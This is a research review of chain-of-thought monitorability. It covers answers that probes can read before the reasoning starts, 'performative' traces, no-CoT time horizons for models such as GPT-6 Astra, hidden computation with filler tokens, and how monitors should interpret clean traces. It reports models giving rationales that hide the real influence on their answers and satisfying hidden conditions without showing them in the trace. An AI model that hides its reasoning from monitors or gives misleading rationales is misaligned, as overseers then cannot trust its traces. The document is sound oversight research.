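The answer marker still depends on the latent steps. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer marker from attending to those steps and to the markers on either side, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The model therefore works out 13 early on, takes the 5 directly from the question, and does the final multiplication and addition at the answer marker.

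With four or more steps in the chain, and even with 31, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, but the last input still went straight to the answer marker. The model can answer this way partly because the steps often discard information about earlier results. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and so turn different intermediate results into the same one. No input does this when 50 is replaced by a prime number such as 41. With that change, accuracy dropped sharply and the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

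Large models that reason in text may well behave differently. These transformers had three layers and learned one artificial task. Their training also pushed their activations at the answer marker to match those of the version that writes out its steps, which may have encouraged them to finish the computation there. A model that reasons in text can instead write "16" in its trace and copy it into the answer, as the R1 distills seem to do.

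Merin found weak signs of late computation in a standard language model that answered two-step sums without writing out any steps. If the model worked out the first sum early and carried the result forward, patching the positions between that sum and the answer should change the answer accordingly. Patching did this in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. The model may have combined everything at the answer position, or it may have fetched the first result from the tokens where the sum appeared.

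### Answers readable before the trace

Other experiments suggest that the answer is available much earlier. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The probe used a single direction, the difference between the average activations for the two answers at the last token before the reasoning:

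$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They used AUC to measure how well this direction predicted the model's eventual answer. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and either replaced the reasoning with "..." or edited it to imply the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

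| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, no reasoning | Answers changed, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted nearly every answer before the model had written anything. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning also tended to improve accuracy most (from 65.4% to 89.6% for Gemma 2 9B).

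On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 1.5B had an AUC of only 0.707, yet removing the reasoning changed none of the model's 50 answers. Cox and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the model forms its answer before it reasons. But as with any forced answer, the model could have worked out its answer after the "...". The probe may also have missed an answer that was already present.

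To test whether the direction affects the answer, they steered the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations at one layer for every token after the prompt. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions. In some cases the model then made up facts to support its new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others it reasoned correctly but gave the opposite conclusion.

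The steering also acted on the answer tokens. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may therefore have come from pushing the final word towards "yes" or "no". Stopping the steering before the answer would separate this direct effect from any effect through the reasoning trace.

The results differed for gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and on every task steering changed hardly any more answers than unrelated pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write, perhaps because reinforcement learning trains them to.

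Decisions about tools may be an exception. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from reasoning models' activations whether the models would call a tool, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering the activations changed the decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace often justified the new decision. This fits the finding that Qwen3-4B almost never changed its choice of tool when its trace was cut short.

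### Easy and hard questions in two large models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used a cleaned-up version of MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer with a probe, a forced answer and a text monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the question and the partial trace. They instructed it not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" if the trace did not yet favour an option.

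Boppana and colleagues' probe learns how much weight to give each token and combines the activations across the whole text so far. For R1 on MMLU, it predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions. An ordinary linear probe, which uses one token at a time, reached 31.9%, and a probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%. On GPQA, the same kind of probe as the first reached 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b. It had been trained on MMLU, so some of the drop may come from the change of dataset.

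On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could predict the model's choice. On GPQA, all three began lower and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace. If the monitor's accuracy rose from 30% to 95% and the probe's from 85% to 98%, the slopes would differ by about 0.52.

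| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if it were undecided although its answer is already available internally. In one example, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% from the start, and the model then went through all four options three times without any change.

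A large gap can also appear when the model is genuinely checking its first guess. A trace that works through four options in turn does not favour any of them at first, so a monitor told to wait for a sign of preference will lag behind the probe. A small gap means only that the two methods improved at the same rate. For R1 on GPQA, the probe still stayed ahead of the monitor.

The probe's accuracy also seems to depend on model size. On MMLU, it averaged 55.4% for the 1.5B R1 distill, 73.4% for the 32B distill and 88.0% for the full R1. Larger models can probably answer more of the questions before they start reasoning.

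### A readable answer can still change

If a probe can predict a model's answer early on, that answer may already be settled, or it may be a first guess that further reasoning could overturn. Another R1 trace in *Reasoning Theater* shows a first guess being overturned. The question was about Python 3, but the probe's confidence in an option that was right for Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38 the difference between the versions came up in the reasoning, and both the trace and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

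In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. These traces are the best candidates for answers decided in advance, but a steady prediction shows only that nothing in the trace changed the answer. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, the answers to anachronism questions could be read almost perfectly in advance and mostly stayed the same when the reasoning was removed, but wrong reasoning still overturned more than half of them. They describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn it.

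A probe may also detect a word the model is about to write. Han and colleagues tested this by training one probe to predict the next option mentioned and another to predict the final answer, both from the same position. They first tested Qwen3.5-4B on artificial puzzles, with its separate thinking phase switched off so that it wrote its reasoning in the response. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, the next-mention probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe only 22.1%, barely above guessing. Swapping activations between two such positions changed the next candidate mentioned in 70% of cases, but the final answer in only 0.5%.

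On MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B's thinking phase on, the order reversed. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above baseline before the trace had mentioned any option letter, so upcoming words can't explain all the early predictions on this kind of question. The two experiments used different tasks, models and probes, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference reversed the result.

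The type of task seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-32B and a smaller model on 12 tasks. In one task, the models had to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 for both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. On questions of knowledge and common sense, the probe's accuracy rose much earlier. But on almost all tasks, the early prediction was less accurate than the model's own answer without reasoning, so it looks more like a rough guess than a final decision.

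Evidence that the answer is fixed before the trace comes mainly from recall, simple judgements and tool choice. It is strongest for small instruction-tuned models, and for R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU. Results on counting tasks, and to a lesser extent R1's results on GPQA, suggest that the answer forms during the trace, and experiments on the R1 distills show how a model can then copy it. Scalena and colleagues could also tell from activations whether a trace had passed its commitment boundary, which is consistent with the answer forming partway through.

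The only direct patching evidence here for an answer completed after the reasoning comes from Liang and Pan's three-layer models. None of these studies looked for where a large model computes the last step when its written trace stops just short of the answer. The two traces ending in "take away 13" and "take away 15" would be a starting point. If patching showed that the model combined 408 and 13 only at the answer position, it would have done the subtraction there. But if a patch at the closing marker could already transfer 395 to the other run, the model would have finished the subtraction before it started to answer, even though the trace doesn't include the result.

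## How much a model can work out without writing anything down

A reasoning trace may stop one subtraction short of the answer, or many steps of algebra short. Whether the model can still answer correctly depends largely on its no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) ability, meaning what it can solve without writing out any reasoning. A model that fails at 17 × 24 − 13 when it has to answer immediately probably can't get to 395 from a trace that only states a plan, unless it writes out the working in its explanation.

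No-CoT ability limits how large a step a model can leave out of its trace, but the whole problem can be much larger. Suppose a model can do about five minutes of a person's work without writing, and it has to total a 60-line invoice that would take a person a minute per line. It would usually fail to total the whole invoice without writing anything down. But if its trace gives a running total for the first 56 lines and then stops, only four minutes of work remain, so the model could give the right total without having written anything about the last four lines.

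Even for the missing step, the limit isn't strict. Tests of no-CoT ability usually allow only a short answer, but a model writing a long program can use the code it has already written as working memory. The model may also have done some work on the last four lines while writing about the others. And a model that can do five minutes of work without writing it down may still write all of it out, so its no-CoT ability indicates only how much could be missing from a trace.

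### Opaque serial depth

One way to estimate the limit is to work it out from the architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. To give "length" an exact meaning, they treat the computation as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a network that computes the function $f$ is

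$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it from an input to an output. The restriction on size is there because a giant look-up table of every possible answer would be shallow but useless. For a language model, the paths that count run from one readable token to the next.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

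- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. That is a depth of 2, because the four units work in parallel.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the four products in two rounds of pairs (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

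The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With eight units per layer instead of four, each of the two sums would take one more round, and the depth would be 11. Running the second layer twice instead would raise the depth from 9 to 13. So in this example, repeating a layer adds more depth than doubling the width.

For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most $11322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. This gives 11,522 for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for the model's maximum of 131,072, an increase of about 1% for a text 128 times as long. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, has a maximum depth of 4,490. These are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function. They also count individual additions and multiplications, so a depth of 11,662 corresponds to far fewer steps of reasoning.

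Recurrent networks carry a hidden state from each token to the next, so every extra token can lengthen the chain of unwritten steps. The number of tokens, rather than its logarithm, therefore adds to the depth.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts text and revises it in up to 48 steps. If the intermediate drafts are readable, the model's depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they aren't, it is roughly 48 times as deep, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

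Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which tokens count as readable. Tokens qualify if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, if nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning, and if nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the classification, even if it makes the trace illegible in practice. A developer can therefore work out the depth before training a model, but can't tell from it whether the finished model's trace will make sense.

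Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open-weight models, this depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Models' ability to answer without a chain of thought has grown much faster, so most of that growth must come from models doing more within a similar depth. Estimating how much a model can work out without writing anything down therefore requires measuring its behaviour as well as its architectural limit.

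### The no-CoT time horizon

The most common measure of a model's no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) ability is its time horizon, the time people typically need for problems that the model solves half the time without writing any steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, builds on earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and co-author. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and fixed output formats that kept the models from reasoning in text before answering.

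They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $k$ controls how sharply success falls as problems get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.5's time horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691). The time horizon for software tasks on which models may reason in writing has doubled faster, about every 182 days. Ward and colleagues say this is because most gains in capability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

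Human times are the weak point of this method. Ward and colleagues had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. As a check, they also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each problem in eight attempts. On that scale, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, with a doubling time of 437 days. The token figure is perhaps more useful here because it measures the unwritten reasoning by how much text another model would have written to do it.

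Some of the benchmarks also test factual recall, which takes little reasoning. But Ward and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in normal use and might do better with other prompts.

### GPT-6 Astra

Extending the trend, Ward and colleagues predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In an evaluation included in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, put Astra's no-CoT time horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes. The institute had little time for testing, and it cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which might have inflated the figure.

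*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at "probably around 15-40 mins", with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. It is a follow-up from the project that produced the three-minute figure for GPT-5.5. The testers told Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and it wrote no reasoning tokens.

This estimate depends on an unusual assumption, that Astra would fail all of ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours. The testers added these because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite had too few long problems to show how long a problem must be before Astra fails. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit, and adding the imaginary benchmarks lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. Adding three imaginary benchmarks of 4, 8 and 16 hours instead gave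 43 minutes, and removing the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes.

One reader objected that the zero scores assumed for untested tasks contradict what the fitted curve predicts. The reply was that the curve isn't informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so zero on a 32-hour problem is a reasonable guess. That guess seems fair for problems that take several days, but it makes the result partly a judgement about tasks nobody tested.

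A model can also solve some problems longer than its time horizon. In the 18.7-minute fit, $k$ is 0.554, so the model's success rate reaches 80% only on problems of about 1.5 minutes, but it would still solve about 22% of problems ten times as long as the horizon. A monitor therefore can't rule out that the model did a step without writing it down just because the step would take a person more than half an hour.

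The horizons also vary greatly by task. On competition mathematics problems, apparently from Greenblatt's earlier work, Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes, close to the institute's figure. It was 28 seconds on crosswords and 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle.

The confidence interval for GPT-5.5 ran from 0.84 to 62 minutes, which includes nearly all the estimates for Astra. Accuracy on the same benchmarks is better evidence that something changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning.

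| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. The testers gave Astra a new system prompt that helped it answer without reasoning. The prompt may explain a small part of the gain, but it seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

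The institute published a newer figure on 2 December 2026. In the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported the measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models the institute had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. At the doubling rate that Ward and colleagues found, that increase would take almost three years. If the institute used the same problems as in September, any contamination would affect both of its figures.

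### Better prediction or more depth

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what drives such changes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, used no-CoT ability as one of two rough proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. They found that it improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model as it stands after pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

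$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers try to reduce when training a base model.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post of 5 December, collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity go on to have greater no-CoT ability after fine-tuning. The post urges all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

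Ordinary text leaves out a lot of working, which could explain the link. An invoice in the training data might list 17 boxes of 24 pens, less 13 pens, and then give the total as 395. To predict that total, the model has to do the arithmetic before it produces the token. But a correlation across models can't establish this explanation alone, because base models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, newer and trained on different data.

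If lower perplexity does cause greater no-CoT ability, then pretraining, which aims to lower perplexity, makes models harder to monitor as a side effect. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale towards more intelligent systems.

How far this accounts for Astra is disputed. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the debate, which began in September when safety researchers said that Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to general capability. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the company believed that monitorability fell because of a jump in intelligence, not because of changes in architecture or training aimed directly at the chain of thought.

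Critics reply that the jump is too large for that explanation. The trend had pointed to 7 minutes by 2028, and even the low end of the September range for Astra is above that. They suspect the cause is Astra's reported looping (also known as recurrent depth) or something in its training. draganover also points to looping as a way to raise no-CoT ability more than lower perplexity alone would.

OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but a difference of that size could still have a large effect. If each look-up in a chain took ten layers (an invented figure), a 60-layer pass could complete six look-ups and a 120-layer pass twelve, so only the deeper model could finish a chain of ten. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups perfectly, and its largest gains were mostly on tasks that need serial reasoning. Extra depth could explain these results, but so could better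 training. If training cut each look-up to six layers, 60 layers would be enough for all ten. Astra's score on Sudoku, which also needs long chains of deduction, rose by only 6 points.

The benchmark results therefore fit both explanations. A clean test would be to train two models on the same data, only one with repeated layers, and compare their no-CoT ability at equal perplexity. OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, so architecture is hard to rule out, but this doesn't show how much of Astra's gain came from looping.

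### Filler tokens

In every measurement described so far, the model answered straight after the question. If a model first writes or reads something else, it gets more forward passes, and recent models can use them even when the text is meaningless, which is a new ability. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots. Later work showed that small transformers could learn to use such filler tokens, but only with special training.

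Greenblatt then found that recent large models benefit without such training. With 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) before the answer, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together rose from 18% to 34%.

Two papers from July 2026 extended this work. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) tested large open-weight models on four tasks: adding a given number to a recalled numerical fact, adding two such facts, finding a letter in a name that the model must first work out, and solving a chain of equations. They put filler (dots, numbers or letters) between the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with filler.

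| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | – | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
| Letter in a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | – |
| Chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

Kimi K2.5 is the only reasoning model of the three, and the researchers suppressed its reasoning by giving it an empty trace. When they asked it to produce the filler itself, it did so in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to as much as 46%.

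Brauer and colleagues also looked for the intermediate steps inside the network when a model adds two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). They used a "logit lens", which applies the network's final conversion from vectors to tokens at earlier layers, to see which number ranked highest at each position. The first fact appeared early in the filler, the second fact later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum didn't. Without filler, correct sums appeared at the answer position itself. This almost directly shows a large model finishing a calculation where it answers, although the lens can't prove that the model used the numbers the lens revealed.

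To test that, they ran pairs of questions that needed different facts and moved the stored attention data for the filler positions from one run into the other. With 100 dots in the one-fact task, the answer to the question the data came from rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the filler positions influence the answer, but the model usually also relies on the question, which it can still read.

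The hidden values are fairly easy to recover. Brauer and colleagues removed whatever the readings had in common across questions and gave a language model the 50 most prominent tokens that remained. The language model identified the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases, without any training on correct answers. However, all four tasks have short, well-defined intermediate values, and a half-formed judgement about an essay would be much harder to find this way.

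*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect varied with the model, the task and the kind of filler. For one Qwen3 model, the filler sequences that hurt accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task.

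Not all of these gains come from hidden work on the question. On multiplication without worked examples, filler still helped the Qwen3 model when Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so those positions could not have computed anything from the question. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention or where the answer stood in the sequence. An increase in accuracy from filler is therefore weaker evidence of hidden computation than the readings and transplants in Brauer and colleagues' experiments.

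Filler tokens barely change opaque serial depth, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. They mainly let the model do more in parallel, such as recalling tungsten's atomic number at one position and carbon's at another. More surprisingly, they also help with a chain of equations, where each step depends on the previous one. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values followed the same order through the layers as in a single pass without filler, but were spread over more positions. The filler seems to help the model carry out the same short chain more reliably, rather than carry out a longer one.

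*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that filler also helps Astra. Astra scored 77.1% on competition mathematics without filler. Counting to 50 before the answer added 6.5 percentage points, counting to 500 added 12.4, and counting to 1,000 added no more than that. Astra already had a perfect score on chains of look-ups without filler, and filler lowered its accuracy on one set of numerical questions about strategy.

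A horizon measured without filler is therefore probably too low for a model that has just finished reasoning, because the reasoning trace and any opening remarks in the answer provide extra positions in which to compute. Greenblatt found that even repeating the question helps, and a model might naturally do that at the start of an answer.

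## What a monitor should do when the reasoning stops before the decision

A reasoning trace is clean if a monitor flags nothing in it. How reassuring a clean trace is depends on whether it includes the step where the model made its decision. One finished trace can't show this, so it makes sense to start by testing where the model usually makes decisions of a given type.

### Four cases

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on business loans and requires income to be at least 1.25 times repayments. One applicant has an income of £66,000 and repayments of £60,000. The ratio is 1.1, so the model should decline the application.

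The tests so far help to tell four cases apart. The second reader here answers immediately, and only its gain from the trace counts.

| Case | Answer without reasoning | Forced answers along the trace | Immediate against explained answer | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision stated in the trace | Usually different | Settle by the time the decision appears in the text | Same | Reaches the decision |
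| Last step missing | Usually different | Settle, though the decision never appears | Same | Reaches it if able to do the missing step |
| Decision made in the answer-stage text | Usually different | Still unsettled when the trace ends | Often different | Fails with the trace alone, succeeds with the explanation added |
| Deciding consideration absent | Sometimes the same | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Often reaches another decision, or gains nothing from the trace |

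If the model calculates the ratio in its trace, compares it with 1.25 and declines the application there, the trace contains the decision. How much a clean trace reassures the monitor then depends on how well the monitor spots problems in text. The monitor should still check that the final answer matches the trace. A tester can also raise the income to £90,000 to see whether the model approves. This test matters more if the model also declines the original application without any reasoning, because the trace may then be post-hoc reasoning.

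If the trace has both amounts and the rule but not the division, only the last step is missing. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a monitor can follow reasoning with gaps if it can fill them in, for example when a model skips 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. A trace without the division is therefore nearly as useful as a complete one, provided the monitor does the division itself and compares the result with the answer. A monitor that only looks for suspicious wording would pass an approval at a ratio of 1.1 even if the rule forbids it.

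This works because the division has one right result. If the missing step is weighing strengths and weaknesses, as with the essay mark, the monitor can only judge whether the decision is reasonable.

If the trace only lists the documents in the file, and the model works out the ratio behind its decision in the explanation, then the model is making the decision while it writes the answer. A monitor can learn very little from a clean trace alone, so it should read the explanation as part of the reasoning.

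The hardest case is a decision that depends on something the model never mentions. Suppose another applicant has a ratio of 1.3, and the model calls the application marginal in its trace and declines it. If the model approves the same application with a different postcode, the decision depended on the postcode. The trace's failure to mention the postcode is no evidence against this. The tests in the table may raise suspicion but can't identify the postcode as the cause, so the tester has to change the facts in the application one at a time.

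In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. They kept only cases where the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time without reasoning, so the model could not have been writing up an answer it already had. Removing one fact at a time showed that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. In its traces, the model almost never used either fact as a reason.

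They also checked whether these facts affected the answer after the reasoning ended. They took traces that the model had written without the fact, cut each one where the forced answer stopped changing, and added the fact to the question while holding the trace and its internal state fixed. For one of the diagnoses, sex then had only about 7% of its full effect on the answer, and the thyroxine entry about 14%. The facts apparently influenced the answer mostly by changing how the model wrote the trace, though the trace's words didn't reveal this, so examining the answer stage more closely would not have found most of the influence. The study used harmless facts and models with at most 31 billion parameters, and its method can't identify which individual responses a fact influenced.

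All these tests need many runs, and some need control over where the trace ends, which usually only a developer or someone running an open-weight model has. They are far too slow for live traffic. It makes more sense to test a sample of each type of task before deployment and then decide what the live monitor has to read for each type. The coverage-grading prompt from Emmons and colleagues is an easy first screen, since any generally capable model can run it.

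### What a clean trace is worth

In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 tasks involve misconduct, so the risk before anyone reads a trace is 1%. The monitor wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 tasks, which produces 198 false alarms and leaves 9,702 tasks correctly unflagged.

If the monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad cases, 10 remain among 9,712 clean traces, and the risk for a clean trace is about 0.1%. If it catches only 20, then 80 remain among 9,782, and the risk is about 0.8%, hardly better than before. In general,

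$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

where $\pi$ is the prior risk, $s$ the share of bad cases that the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate.

The number of alarms is a poor guide to which monitor is in use. The better monitor raises 288 alarms and the worse one raises 218, so someone who watches only the total could mistake the lower figure for a sign of better behaviour.

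An average catch rate can mislead too. Suppose the model writes down its deciding reason in 50 of the 100 bad cases, and the monitor catches 45 of those but only 2 of the other 50. The monitor misses 53 cases, which leaves a risk of about 0.5%, and in 48 of them the model didn't write down its deciding reason. An operator who had tested the monitor only on misconduct that the model reasons about openly would have expected it to catch 90% of bad cases.

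### What the monitor gets to read

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations to measure such catch rates. In intervention tests, the monitor has to detect the influence of an added hint or a similar change. Process tests use problems with few possible solution routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome tests, it has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheats in its code.

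The score is g-mean², which Xiong and colleagues used. It is the monitor's catch rate multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. The two invented monitors above would score 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88 and 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.20. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

The score doesn't reflect how common misconduct is or which error is worse. A monitor that catches 90% of misconduct and clears 60% of benign traces scores 0.54, as does one with those rates reversed. If the prior probability of misconduct is 1%, the risk that remains after a monitor clears a trace is 0.17% for the first and 0.45% for the second, but the first raises four times as many false alarms.

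In intervention tests, there is also no way to know which individual answers the hint caused. If the model picks option D 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it, at least (50 − 20)/50 = 60% of the D answers are due to the hint. A monitor that reports the influence in 30% of the D answers is therefore scored as catching half of the influenced ones. When the hint has little or no effect, this calculation mostly measures noise. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the rest to compute the score. With that change, an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run turned out to be an artefact.

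In December 2025, OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that in almost every setting a monitor did much better with the reasoning trace than with only the actions and final output. Giving the monitor more time to reason improved its performance more when it could read the trace.

The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 compares the same three kinds of monitor.

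| Monitor | What it reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | Input and trace | Lower score at most trace lengths |
| Actions only | Input, output, tool calls and their results | Higher score |
| Full context | All of these | Lower score at most output lengths |

Monitors without the trace still did substantially worse overall than the other two kinds. The full-context monitors' score probably fell because they had depended so much on the trace.

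Most of the drop in the trace-only score came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. Among longer traces of matched length, the gap mostly disappeared on several tests, but it remained on one about destructive actions and one about health questions that include a patient's opinion. On the health questions, adding the opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the trace contained an "independent-looking rationale".

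The action-only monitor improved on those health questions because Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often. An answer can therefore reveal an influence that is missing from the trace. Astra's action-only score was also higher on two other tests, but OpenAI attributes this to the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

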